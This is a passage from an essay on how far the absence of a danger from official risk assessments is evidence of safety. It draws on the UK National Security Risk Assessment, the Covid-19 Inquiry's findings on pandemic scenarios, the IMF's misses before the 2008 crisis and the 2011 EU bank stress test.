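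The committee sided with Vallance. It concluded that the two-year horizon led officials to underrate unlikely and chronic risks and would leave assessments of fast-changing risks out of date. It recommended a five-year horizon with annual reassessment, plus a 15-year assessment for risks that are chronic, unlikely, unpredictable in timing or among the most significant.

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted part of this. They agreed to measure risks over periods of up to five years where appropriate, and to update them continuously. They kept two years for malicious risks because they thought the uncertainty was unacceptably high beyond that. They neither accepted nor rejected the proposal for 15-year assessments.

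Changes to the time horizon also make editions hard to compare. The 2020 and 2026 registers have the same five likelihood bands, but the bands covered the next year in 2020 and, for non-malicious risks, the next five years in 2026. A non-malicious risk with a steady 0.5% chance each year would score 2 in 2020. Its chance over five years is about 2.5%, so it would score 3 in 2026 even though the risk had not changed.

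### Separate lists for acute and chronic risks

The NSRA used to include chronic risks along with acute ones. The methodology note's examples of chronic risks include modern slavery and child sexual abuse. Because a chronic risk has no single event, officials told departments to write its scenario as an increase or decrease in the problem over a set period. A department could therefore end up scoring only how much worse a problem might become, and not the harm the problem was already causing.

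The Royal Academy of Engineering's reviewers found this arrangement unsatisfactory. They consulted more than 130 people and organisations that produced or used the assessment, and heard that the risks were too different to compare meaningfully. Chronic risks also confused some local planners. The reviewers recommended that the NSRA focus on acute risks and that officials assess chronic ones through a separate but linked process.

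The UK government agreed, but chronic risks were on neither list for about two years, between the 2023 register and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The government described the latter as its first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term risks.

A reader can check roughly whether an acute risk was eligible for the register, but the newer document makes this harder for chronic risks. The UK government says officials chose the 26 chronic risks by consulting experts inside and outside government, but it gives no threshold of likelihood or impact. If a slow-moving problem is missing, the reader can't tell whether it failed a test, was left out in favour of a more pressing problem or never came up.

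A sudden catastrophe that could first happen in ten years' time also has no natural place in either list, because it is too far off for the register and too abrupt for the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Officials might mention it as one way in which a chronic risk, such as climate change or AI, could develop. The 15-year assessments that the Lords committee wanted would have helped to fill this gap.

### Likelihood, scenarios and the length of the list

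Some criticism of the NSRA came from inside government before the pandemic. In July 2019 the chief scientific advisers of several departments wrote to the Cabinet Office about how officials defined reasonable worst-case scenarios, and the effect of this on the scores, and about how they assessed risks that depend on one another. In the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's reply, *2019 National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA)*, Hammond (2019) agreed that these should be the priorities.

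The choice of scenario can affect which dangers reach the list. The Royal Academy of Engineering's reviewers warned that a single scenario can mask the cumulative risk from many variations. Suppose a type of accident could happen in ten different ways, each with a 1 in 200,000 chance in the next year. If a department proposed them one at a time, all ten would fall below the threshold, even though the chance of at least one happening is about 1 in 20,000, five times the threshold. Asking departments for generic scenarios should prevent this, but only if the scenarios describe the danger broadly enough.

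The government promised to include several scenarios for a risk when this would reduce uncertainty, or when the scenarios would differ in their impacts and the response needed. The 2026 register seems to reflect this promise, since it has separate entries for tidal, river and surface water flooding.

The critics objected more fundamentally to the role of likelihood. The Lords committee found that the likelihood of many risks is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and that the matrix could therefore create false confidence. If officials estimate a danger's chance at 1 in 200,000, and the true figure could be three times higher or lower, they can't know which side of the threshold it is on. The Royal Academy of Engineering's reviewers proposed a matrix that plots impact against preparedness instead. Officials would consider any danger with a non-zero likelihood and ask how ready the country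 was for its consequences.

Listing every risk with a non-zero likelihood would stop officials from dismissing a danger because of a guess about its probability. But "non-zero" excludes almost nothing, so they would need another way to limit the list, and choosing by impact alone would favour the most extreme scenarios anyone could imagine. The reviewers accepted that likelihood remains useful for frequent events such as natural hazards, and for preparations that the government cannot scale up quickly. Officials kept the matrix of likelihood and impact and agreed to consider giving vulnerability more weight.

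UK officials seem to have changed how they score impact. Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that averaging the scores for different kinds of harm did not produce a meaningful number, and that officials should break the effects down. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, the most severe consequences now drive the score. This should raise the scores of dangers that mainly cause one kind of harm, such as a disease that kills many people but leaves buildings and power lines untouched.

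The committee also thought that the NSRA was too long. The 2019 edition covered more than 130 risks, and the committee complained that trying to be exhaustive made it less useful for planning. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, thought that even the 38 risks in the 2020 public register gave little guidance on where to spend money. David Blagden, an academic who gave evidence, suggested that the list kept growing because officials did not want events to prove them wrong. Defensive listing of this kind raises g, the chance that a danger is listed even though it isn't serious.

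The committee proposed instead organising the document around consequences that many emergencies share, with a smaller list of risks that are very damaging or need special plans. The government replied that it already combined the impacts of all NSRA risks into general planning assumptions, and it did not promise a shorter list. The public register grew from 38 risks to 89 in 2023, when the Cabinet Office (2023) first aligned it with the structure and content of the classified NSRA. The 2026 edition has 87 individual risks and eight linked scenarios.

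I think planners have strong reasons to prefer a short list, because they have limited time and can use the same preparations for many emergencies. But a short list is worse for a reader who wants to learn from omissions. In the previous section's main example, the list included about 65% of serious dangers and 9% of the others, so an omission lowered a 10% belief that a danger was serious to about 4%. If officials cut the list so that it included 30% of serious dangers and 1% of the others, an omission would lower that belief only to about 7%. A listing would raise it to about 77%, compared with 44% for the longer list.

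### How other countries differ

The Lords committee was interested in a system for dealing with uncertain dangers by Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher. He told the committee that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of it. The system rates each risk on nine criteria, which include not only its probability and the extent of the damage but also how uncertain the assessment is, whether the damage is reversible and how long it takes to appear. It then sorts the risks into six classes, with names from Greek mythology, according to how a government should manage them.

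Several of these classes correspond to reasons for leaving a danger out of the NSRA. "Damocles" risks, such as an accident at a large chemical plant, are very improbable and very damaging, so the British likelihood threshold might exclude some of them. "Pythia" risks, such as the effects of human interventions in ecosystems, have highly uncertain likelihood and impact, and British officials might decide there is too little evidence to assess them. "Cassandra" risks, such as climate change, are likely and severe, but their damage comes long after its cause and may be outside the NSRA's time horizon.

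Renn's system assigns highly uncertain dangers to a particular class instead of excluding them. If assessors used the system fully, the absence of an uncertain danger from their list would be somewhat stronger evidence than its absence from the British one. The committee recommended grouping the NSRA's risks this way, but the government promised only to give the classes due consideration. Grouping alone would not have changed which risks were listed, since officials would have grouped only those that had already met the thresholds.

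According to Hilton, the Swiss government sends its whole risk assessment to an academic institute for an independent second opinion, whereas the British expert panels review particular risks. An outside institute may notice a danger that no department wanted to propose, so its review should raise d, the chance that the assessors detect a serious danger. It would do less about dangers outside the assessment's scope if the government asked it to work within the same rules.

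Other countries' assessments may be no better than Britain's, despite its problems. Hilton judged that the UK managed risk reasonably well compared with other countries and had been a world leader, and the Lords committee noted that other countries had admired its system before Covid-19. So if a danger is missing from several national lists, a reader should compare the lists' time horizons and thresholds before treating each omission as new evidence.

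## Scenario choice: the pandemic Britain did not plan for

A danger can meet every criterion for inclusion in the NSRA and still not appear there at the scale that matters. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, officials described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk facing the UK. They had a separate entry for new infectious diseases other than influenza. Neither entry described a new non-influenza disease that spread through the whole population, which is what reached Britain in early 2020.

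In *Module 1 report*, the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett (2024) compared the reasonable worst-case scenarios in three editions of the classified assessment. The 2014 and 2016 editions were called the National Risk Assessment, which officials merged into the NSRA in 2019.

| Edition | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Emerging infectious disease: deaths | Emerging infectious disease: people ill |
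|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | Half the population | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives the official UK death toll from Covid-19 as 225,668, which is more than 1,100 times the 2019 figure for an emerging disease and a little over a quarter of the figure for influenza. The toll was this high despite lockdowns and, later, vaccines.

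Officials estimated 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza and 200 from an emerging disease because they assumed 32.8 million cases of the first and 2,000 of the second. In the 2019 influenza entry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), they assumed that half of a population of 65.6 million would fall ill and that 2.5% of those would die. In the 2014 entry for emerging diseases, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging infectious diseases*, they assumed a fatality rate of up to 10%, so they expected the new disease to be up to four times as deadly per case.

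The number of cases depended in turn on what officials assumed about the response. For influenza they left out the effect of any countermeasures because they could not predict it. For an emerging disease they assumed that infection control and basic contact tracing would stop the outbreak. Reasonable worst-case scenarios are supposed to put risks on the same basis, but the difference between these two death tolls partly reflected the more optimistic assumption about public health measures in the emerging disease scenario.

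### The 2019 entry

The 2019 entry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Disease*, is uncomfortable to read now because much of it proved right. The scenario is an outbreak of a new respiratory coronavirus that starts in another country and reaches the UK before anyone has identified it. Officials thought it might resemble the 2015 outbreak in South Korea of MERS, a coronavirus disease that people mostly catch from camels or in hospitals, or might spread globally, as the related disease SARS did in 2003. They estimated 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties.

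They gave this scenario a likelihood of 0.5% to 5%. They reasoned that new infections pass from animals to people fairly often but seldom spread easily from person to person, and that MERS had never spread in a sustained way outside households and hospitals. They also recorded "significant uncertainty" about how often a new infection would become able to spread easily between people. The size of any outbreak depends mainly on that ability, so it makes sense that they recorded only low confidence in their estimate of the impact.

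However, a low confidence rating does not change a risk's score. The entry still had an impact score of 3 out of 5, and a planner who looked only at the matrix would have seen a moderate risk.

The likelihood is also easy to misread because it applies only to an outbreak like the one in the scenario. Officials gave no probability for a much larger one. Suppose there was a 5% chance of an outbreak that killed 200 people and a 0.1% chance of one that killed 200,000. The expected deaths would be 10 from the first and 200 from the second. Officials could have estimated the smaller outbreak correctly and still left out about 95% of the expected deaths.

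Earlier versions show that the assessors had some idea of this. In a 2018 draft, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry as *Risk assessment template* (2023), they estimated 40 to 70 deaths in Britain based on South Korea's outbreak alone, which had 186 cases and 38 deaths. They also warned that sustained human-to-human transmission of a new airborne disease was possible. By the final version they had raised the estimate to 200 deaths and lowered their confidence in the impact from moderate to low. Both changes were in the right direction but far too small.

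The 2016 entry, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2024), comes close to contradicting itself. Officials judged in the scenario description that a new disease was "unlikely to present a wider threat to the UK through sustained spread". A few pages later, they wrote that a respiratory pathogen "could spread widely", as influenza does. They chose the Black Death, which they said had killed about 60% of Europe's population, for the upper end of the range. The Cabinet Office's summary volume for 2016 repeated the judgement that a wider threat was unlikely but left out the sentence about respiratory pathogens.

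The people who wrote the entry knew that a new respiratory disease might spread through the country, but they did not turn that possibility into a scenario with a death toll, a score and a list of what the country would need.

The public had even less information. In July 2020, Hilton and two colleagues at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, research centres at Cambridge and Oxford, pointed out to a parliamentary committee that the 2017 public register gave a toll of "up to 100 fatalities" for emerging diseases. That figure was below the bottom of the classified range from the year before.

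### How one outbreak became the model

The figure of 200 deaths goes back to the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee that advised the Department of Health. Its *Draft Minutes of the 100th meeting* (2013) record that it discussed the national scenarios for infectious disease on 14 February 2013. According to Hallett, the committee thought an emerging disease of this kind was likely, but cautioned that it could not yet quantify the likelihood or impact of anything further.

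The department made an estimate anyway. It took the 2002–03 SARS outbreak, which infected more than 8,000 people worldwide before health authorities contained it, and scaled it to a British outbreak with a "maximum" of 200 deaths. In the 2014 entry, officials wrote that the committee had endorsed the figures. The committee may have agreed only that they were a fair picture of another SARS, not that no new disease would do worse, and a reader of the entry could not tell which it had meant.

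SARS was a poor guide to the worst that could happen because that outbreak could be stopped. Officials gave one reason why in 2022, when they rewrote the emerging disease entry (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Human, Animal and Plant Disease*, 2024). In the new scenario, the authorities regain control of an outbreak whose victims show visible symptoms before or as they become infectious. If people can pass on a disease before they look ill, isolating the sick comes too late. By 10 February 2020, officials supporting the government's scientific advisers could not rule out that the new coronavirus spread before symptoms appeared.

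Officials had another reason for optimism. In successive assessments between 2008 and 2019, they wrote that the Department of Health had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, the government produced no UK-wide plan for SARS, MERS or any similar disease. The Inquiry received only interim plans by two public health agencies, one from 2003 and one from 2014, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

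The other half of the explanation is that officials assumed the influenza entry would represent every pandemic well enough. This fits the rule, described in the previous section, against listing several scenarios with very similar consequences. A coronavirus pandemic would also fill hospitals, overwhelm mortuaries and keep much of the workforce at home, so officials could easily have regarded a separate entry as a duplicate. As a result, the assessment had entries for a small coronavirus outbreak and an influenza pandemic, but none for a pandemic caused by a coronavirus or any other pathogen.

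The assumption had some basis. When the new virus arrived, the SAGE secretariat's *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* (2020) compared it with the influenza scenario rather than the emerging disease entry. (SAGE is the group of scientists who advise the government in emergencies, and WN-CoV was a provisional name for the virus.) Officials initially estimated that 1–3% of cases would die, close to the 2.5% in the influenza scenario, so influenza was a good stand-in for planning mortuary space.

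The influenza scenario was less useful to anybody who wanted to stop the disease. The paper put influenza's incubation period at one to three days and the new virus's at about five days on average, with a range of 2 to 14. A longer incubation period gives contact tracers more time to find people before they become infectious, so large-scale testing and tracing could be more useful against such a virus than against influenza. Britain had no testing and tracing system that it could scale up. It had stockpiled antiviral drugs and agreed in advance to buy influenza vaccine, but the entries for drugs and vaccines in the paper's column on the new virus read "Unknown".

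Hallett counted this reliance on a single scenario as the first of five flaws in British risk assessment. Officials had put too much weight on influenza and its likelihood, which implied to the assessment's users that they need not prepare separately for any other disease on that scale. The other four flaws were that officials planned to cope with a disease rather than to prevent its spread, neglected the way one emergency sets off others, overlooked long-term risks and vulnerable people, and did not connect the assessment to the country's capabilities.

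Even the influenza figure was partly a planning choice. Hilton's group quoted the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told MPs in 2011 that the true worst case was a bird flu that killed 60% of those infected. He said planners had felt this to be "almost unpreparable for" and had used the 1918 influenza instead. In 2019 officials described a variation in which 10% of patients died, causing 3.28 million deaths, but they scored the milder version. The size of a scenario therefore reflects what officials think the country could usefully prepare for as well as what they think might happen. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the official reviewer, Dame Deirdre Hine, worried that people would mistake these scenarios for predictions.

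Suppose a reader in 2019 thought there was a 10% chance that a non-influenza pandemic was a serious risk to Britain, then learned that the NSRA had no scenario for one. Suppose also that officials would have left it out 90% of the time if the risk was serious, because influenza was supposed to represent it, and 98% of the time if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.92, so the reader's probability should have fallen only to about 9.3%. These numbers are invented, but the omission would have offered much reassurance only if the reader thought officials were far more likely than this to write a separate scenario for a serious risk.

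### Whether officials should have seen it

Several witnesses and government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this, concluding that the recent SARS and MERS outbreaks made a coronavirus outbreak on a pandemic scale foreseeable. She called the absence of such a scenario a fundamental error by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat.

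That verdict is easier to reach after a coronavirus pandemic than before one. But officials had already put the possibility in writing, in the 2016 sentence about wide spread and the 2018 warning about sustained transmission. Outsiders had gone further. Hilton's group cited a 2016 World Economic Forum report, according to which a disease like SARS could kill tens of millions of people.

Experts throughout the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepted that it still is. She thought it rational to have had one scenario for influenza and one for a smaller outbreak like SARS, but objected that officials had not developed any others.

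Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach to the Inquiry. She said that officials could not reasonably plan for everything, and that the system relied on using a few scenarios to identify what the country needed and then adapting quickly. She added that planning for several pandemics would have taken too many resources, and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

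Limited staff may partly explain the omission. The 2019 assessment covered more than 130 risks, and Hilton's group put the secretariat's staff at 94, against 330 at the Swiss civil protection office and 670 at the Norwegian one, although the Norwegian agency also handles cybersecurity. But the emerging disease entry already had three variations, one of which included drug-resistant gonorrhoea. A fourth, in which the coronavirus in the main scenario escaped control, would have taken a few paragraphs and some arithmetic. Ministers might have declined to build the capability to deal with it because of the expense, but the expense was no reason for officials to leave the possibility unscored.

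Who checked the work may also matter. The Cabinet Office named five expert groups that challenged the 2016 assessment, covering behavioural science, chemical and other unconventional weapons, casualties, cyber-attacks and natural hazards. None of the five specialised in infectious disease. The department's own advisers did, but the entry left out their main caution.

### Copies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland

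Hallett found that the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which are responsible for health, had largely copied the UK's risk assessment in their own. Their assessments would therefore have been of little use as a second opinion to a reader in 2019.

The Scottish Government published its only Scottish Risk Assessment in 2018. Its officials started from the UK assessment and replaced the UK population figures with Scottish ones. Northern Ireland's officials used the UK approach in their 2009 and 2013 assessments, added little about infectious disease, and did not update the assessments before the pandemic. The Welsh Government had no national risk register. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, told the Inquiry that it had made sense to rely on the UK government's expertise and capacity.

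Drakeford's point is fair for a small government with limited staff, and it also explains why the extra documents added so little evidence. Suppose a reader treated the UK omission as fairly strong evidence, with the likelihood ratio of 0.39 from the earlier example. Three independent omissions, in the UK, Scottish and Northern Irish assessments, would lower a 10% probability to about 0.6%. If the Scottish and Northern Irish officials simply adopted the UK's list, the probability should fall only to about 4%, the result of the UK omission alone. Even 4% is too low, because the UK omission was itself weak evidence.

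A further omission in Wales had a different cause. In 2014 the Welsh Government's corporate register, which listed risks to its own work, included pandemic influenza. By 2019 officials had combined all civil emergencies into a single item called a "disruption event". Influenza no longer appeared by name, although it was then at the top of the UK's list.

### The new pandemic entries

In the 2022 NSRA, officials replaced the influenza scenario with a generic pandemic that has no assumed route of transmission. They listed a coronavirus, an enterovirus (a family that includes polio) and a sexually transmitted infection as variations. Exactly as in the 2019 influenza scenario, half the population falls ill, and of those, 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die. The death toll rose from 820,000 to 840,000 only because the population had grown.

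The revised assessment kept a separate entry for a smaller outbreak, now with up to 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of 25%, or about 500 deaths. It also added a useful warning that if the authorities fail to contain the outbreak, the result would be a large epidemic or a pandemic, which has its own entry. The 2019 version did not include this link. Hallett welcomed the changes but thought them unfinished, and recommended that all four governments stop relying on single scenarios.

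The UK government keeps the two risks apart in the same way in its 2026 public register. The pandemic entry is for "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a pathogen not yet identified. Officials give it the highest impact score and assume that half of people would fall ill, though they acknowledge that the share could be higher or lower. They list an outbreak of an emerging disease, such as Ebola or hantavirus, as a separate risk. In an earlier online edition, the Cabinet Office explained that it still bases its planning assumptions on a respiratory disease, because experts consider that the most likely cause of the next pandemic.

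UKHSA, the government's public health agency, published its own *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) a month before the 2026 register came out. Its analysts gave influenza and coronavirus pandemics separate scenarios, and put the coronavirus toll at 100,000 deaths in the first year. They left out disease X, explaining that their method did not suit an entirely hypothetical threat and that they expected such a disease to resemble one of their scenarios, though they could not guarantee it. A disease at the top of one official list is therefore absent from another for a reason unrelated to its severity.

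UKHSA's analysts made an assumption much like the one officials had made about influenza, but they stated it and had 22 listed risks to fall back on instead of two. They also acknowledged that they had not modelled a pandemic for every route of transmission, and that this may make respiratory diseases look worse than others. Their two scenarios for sexually transmitted and blood-borne infections are drug-resistant gonorrhoea and a fall in hepatitis B vaccination among people who inject drugs. Neither is on the scale of HIV, which spread around the world by the same routes, and UKHSA has said future editions may include a pandemic of that kind.

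## Detection: institutions that missed the 2008 financial crisis

The officials who compiled the NSRA could point to the long list of risks they had to cover. The IMF had the narrower job of watching for threats to economic and financial stability, which plainly included a banking crisis in the United States, but it gave no clear warning of one before 2008. Anyone reassured by the lack of a warning was relying mainly on d, the chance that the assessors would detect a serious danger.

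The danger had grown for years as American lenders issued more and more subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit records) and banks packaged them into securities to sell to investors around the world. US house prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007, rising defaults had ruined some hedge funds and mortgage companies. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, credit became scarce around the world, and the worst economic crisis since the 1930s followed.

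The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works at arm's length from the Fund's managers and Executive Board, examined the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007 in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011). Evaluators read the IMF's public and internal documents and interviewed staff, Board members and national officials. They assessed whether the IMF had noticed the weaknesses that made the financial system fragile, and whether it had told anyone. They did not fault it for failing to predict the date or size of the crisis. They used hindsight deliberately, because they wanted to find lessons rather than people to blame.

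### What the IMF told its members

In April 2006, IMF officials said the near-term outlook for financial stability was "as good as it gets" (IMF, *Transcript of a Press Conference on the Global Financial Stability Report*, 2006).

These institutions were optimistic largely because they expected losses from defaults to be spread widely. A bank can pass the risk of default to others by selling a loan or by buying a credit derivative, a contract that pays out if the borrower defaults. If thousands of investors each hold a small piece of the risk, a wave of defaults should not bring down any one bank. In the IMF's *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006), the official record of a Board discussion that March, the directors agreed that spreading credit risk had made the financial system "more resilient and stable".

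The directors cautioned that these markets had grown up in good times and that no severe credit downturn had tested them. They also noted that supervisors had too little information to measure how much risk had left the banks or to follow where it went. They even named subprime lending as the main area of concern in the mortgage market. But they thought trouble in the weaker parts of the financial markets was unlikely to threaten the whole system, and they wanted regulators to rely more on markets to correct themselves.

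The IMF's global reports listed the danger but rated it low. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found the same pattern in several editions of the *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly review of markets. Staff described many of the risks that later materialised, but in general terms, without estimating how large the losses might be, and under a reassuring headline.

The true omissions were in the IMF's reports on individual countries. IMF staff first analysed subprime lending in their July 2007 report on the United States, more than six months after problems had surfaced. Until then they had mostly praised American regulation and financial innovation, and held both up as an example to others. They told Germany that its banks needed to innovate more, and remarked that Canada's conservative banks earned less than American ones. In Iceland, where the banks had grown from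 about 100% of annual output in 2003 to almost 1,000%, they worried mainly that the economy was overheating.

The IMF did warn repeatedly about a different risk, a crash in the dollar. The United States was borrowing heavily from abroad, and staff feared that foreign investors would suddenly sell their dollar assets. When the crisis came, investors instead rushed to buy dollars because they seemed safe.

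### Failing to see and failing to say

An assessor may not notice a danger, or may notice it and not report it. The evaluators grouped the causes under analysis, organisation, internal governance and politics, but most fit one of these two failures.

Most of these omissions were failures to see the risk. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office blamed groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to leave its shared assumptions unexamined. Most of the staff were macroeconomists, who study economies as a whole. They believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble and that crises seldom happened in rich countries. Their standard model treated money and asset markets in only the most rudimentary way, so it was little use for studying how a banking collapse might cause a recession. Departments also worked in isolation. In one survey, almost half of respondents in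 the departments that cover individual countries seldom or never used the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report*. As a result, warnings the IMF had already published did not reach its reports on the countries concerned.

Other causes involve staff not saying what they thought. Senior staff told the evaluators that strong dissent could "ruin one's career". Economists who worked on large countries doubted that their managers would support them in a dispute with those countries' governments. One described the final meetings with a large country's officials as negotiations over wording. Staff reported no overt pressure of this kind from the United States, and the evaluators concluded that political constraints had not been a major factor, except possibly for self-censorship.

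Hungary may be a case where IMF staff saw a danger but said little about it. Since 2001 the IMF had run an internal check, the Vulnerability Exercise, to identify emerging economies at risk of a crisis. Using data up to September 2007, the exercise gave a medium or high risk rating to every country that later asked for an emergency programme, including Hungary. But the headline message of the IMF's 2007 report on Hungary was that short-term risks had receded.

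A few causes could have kept staff either from noticing a risk or from reporting one they had noticed. IMF staff relied on American and British regulators' view that their banks were sound, partly because those regulators had better data and employed many excellent economists. Staff who were that impressed might never have doubted the regulators, or might have kept their doubts to themselves. The IMF also left rich countries out of the Vulnerability Exercise, although some senior staff and directors had suggested including them in 2003 and 2004. The evaluators could not fully establish why, but some senior staff said that telling those governments would have been uncomfortable. If that was the reason, fear of having to say something unwelcome stopped the staff from looking. In 2009 they ran a new version of the exercise on data from 2006, and it put the United States, the United Kingdom and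 Iceland at high risk of a crisis. But they had designed the new version after the crisis, so this was an easy test to pass.

The IMF seems mostly to have failed to see the crisis coming, rather than to have seen it and kept quiet. If staff had been hiding their concerns from the public, they should have been gloomier in the Board's confidential sessions. The evaluators found that these discussions largely matched the public message, and that as late as July 2007 staff were revising their growth forecast upwards.

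Some people inside the IMF had doubts that outsiders could not know about. In spring 2005 one director said that the staff's favourable assessment merely described "the calm before the storm". Most of the staff who reviewed the 2006 stability report, along with the IMF's managers and many directors, were not convinced that innovation had made the financial system more resilient. The published summary recorded that the directors agreed it had, so its readers would have thought the experts more united than they were.

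In their formal reply (IMF 2011), IMF staff disputed parts of the evaluators' diagnosis. They said that "groupthink" was as much a description as an explanation, and that the vast majority of financial experts had also missed the crisis. They also said they had mentioned many of the weaknesses but misjudged their importance, and that they had lacked data on banks' hidden exposures. The evaluators' argument about data was stronger. In April 2008, without access to any more data, the IMF estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion. Staff who lacked the data to locate the risks should also have been less confident that those risks were held safely.

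### The warnings that existed

Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's chief economist, gave one of the best warnings. He spoke in a personal capacity in August 2005 at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, argued that investment managers had reason to take more risk because they gained more by beating their rivals than they lost by falling behind. They could hide the risk by choosing bets that paid a little in most years and lost a great deal in a rare bad one, such as guaranteeing someone else's debts. They also had reason to copy one another, since a manager who loses money along with everyone else can blame the crash.

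Banks might not be a steadying influence. They sold much of the ordinary risk on mortgages but typically kept the part that takes the first losses, and used the freed capacity to take on more complicated risks. They could hedge these only while markets had plenty of buyers and sellers. In a panic, investors might doubt the banks just when everyone else needed to borrow from them. Rajan concluded that the changes in finance might have created a greater, "albeit still small", probability of "a catastrophic meltdown".

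Rajan also criticised the inference that a long calm showed the system was safe, which is a kind of argument from silence. A system with a 1% chance of collapsing in any year has about an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without a collapse. If the yearly risk is 3%, that chance is still about 54%. Two decades of calm are therefore only weak evidence that the yearly risk is 1% rather than 3%.

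Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, responded at the same session in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. Kohn (2005) said his view owed much to what he called the Greenspan doctrine, after Fed chairman Alan Greenspan, who had great faith in private interest and technological change. The IMF put Rajan's speech on its website but did not follow it up. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, most staff considered the danger improbable, and some people said colleagues had resented Rajan for taking the lead on finance.

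Another warning came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. *Is price stability enough?* (White 2006), written in a personal capacity, argued that low inflation had not prevented earlier crises. Prices were stable before the Great Depression of the 1930s, Japan's long slump from the 1990s and the South-East Asian crisis of the late 1990s, but credit, asset prices and investment had risen sharply before each. By 2006, household debt was at a record high in the United States and many other countries, and the extra return that investors demanded for taking risks was at a record low in many markets. White hoped it would not take a "disorderly unwinding" to prove that the world had been on a dangerous path.

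The BIS itself gave a milder warning. In the *Conclusion* to its June 2006 annual report, it called continued strong growth the "best bet" but warned that accumulated imbalances might unwind and cause turmoil in financial markets.

People without special access were also worried. In 2004 the FBI warned of an "epidemic" of mortgage fraud, and by mid-2006 American newspapers and magazines were running front-page stories about the housing bubble.

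None of these warnings was a forecast. Rajan thought a meltdown improbable, and White's worst case began with a burst of inflation that forced central banks to raise interest rates sharply. A fair judgement would also count warnings about crises that never happened, since people remember the famous successes.

### What a reader could have concluded in 2006

Suppose a reader in 2006 thought there was a 10% chance that a severe banking crisis was building in a large rich country. If the IMF would have warned clearly of 80% of such crises and raised a false alarm 5% of the time, the absence of a clear warning should have lowered the reader's estimate to about 2%. If it would have warned of only 30%, the estimate should have fallen only to about 7.6%. These figures are invented, and a single missed crisis can't show which detection rate is closer to the truth. But the reader could have suspected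 before the crisis that 30% was more realistic than 80%.

The best clue was that, in the Board's own summary, the directors reassured people about something they admitted they could not observe well. They agreed that spreading risk had made the system safer, but two sentences later they said that supervisors lacked the information to see where the risk was going.

The IMF's track record was another clue, because a series of reviews since the Asian crisis had urged it to connect its work on finance with its work on the wider economy. It had also never carried out its most thorough check, the Financial Sector Assessment Program, on the United States. The US authorities did not agree to one, despite repeated requests between 2004 and 2007. The lack of a check was not evidence that American banks were healthy or unhealthy. A completed check might not have helped much, since in a follow-up in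 Britain in February 2006 the IMF noted several of the right risks but still called the banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies.

The Federal Reserve, the British authorities and the IMF were all calm before the 2008 crisis. The IMF largely relied on the national authorities for its view of their banks, so its calm added little evidence that a crisis was unlikely. The BIS was a more useful second opinion, and it was less calm.

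### Shocks that a stress test leaves out

The evaluators also criticised the IMF's stress tests of national banking systems. These typically left out liquidity shocks, in which a bank's lenders refuse to renew their loans, and second-round effects, such as one bank's losses damaging others. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, a number of officials and staff thought the tests might have caused complacency, because nobody had explicitly discussed these limits.

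In July 2011, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates the European Union's bank supervisors, published the results of a new stress test. According to its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report*, the aim was to see how banks would cope with an "adverse but plausible" scenario in which economic output fell 4 percentage points below the forecast, and unemployment and house prices also worsened.

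Investors at the time feared that Greece would not repay its debts in full, and many European banks owned Greek government bonds. The supervisors included losses on government bonds, but the size of the loss depended on how a bank held them. They applied a "haircut", a cut in market value, to bonds in the trading book, which a bank intends to sell. For bonds in the banking book, which a bank intends to keep, banks only had to set aside larger provisions against a possible default.

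For example, suppose a bank holds €10 billion of one government's bonds, €9 billion of them in the banking book. Suppose also that the test cuts the value of the trading book by 25% and requires banks to assume a 20% chance of default in the banking book, with a 40% loss if it happens. The provisions are then 8% of €9 billion, or €720 million. These percentages are illustrative.

| Where the bank holds the bonds | Amount | Loss in the test | Loss if the government repays only half |
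|---|---|---|---|
| Trading book | €1 billion | €0.25 billion | €0.5 billion |
| Banking book | €9 billion | €0.72 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Total | €10 billion | €0.97 billion | €5 billion |

A bank could therefore pass the test and still fail in an actual default, which would cost it about five times as much. City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* pointed out that the supervisors had no scenario in which a government defaulted. Syed Kamall, a British member of the European Parliament, complained that markets already pointed to a 50% loss on Greek debt. Eurozone leaders and private creditors agreed on a loss of that size in late October.

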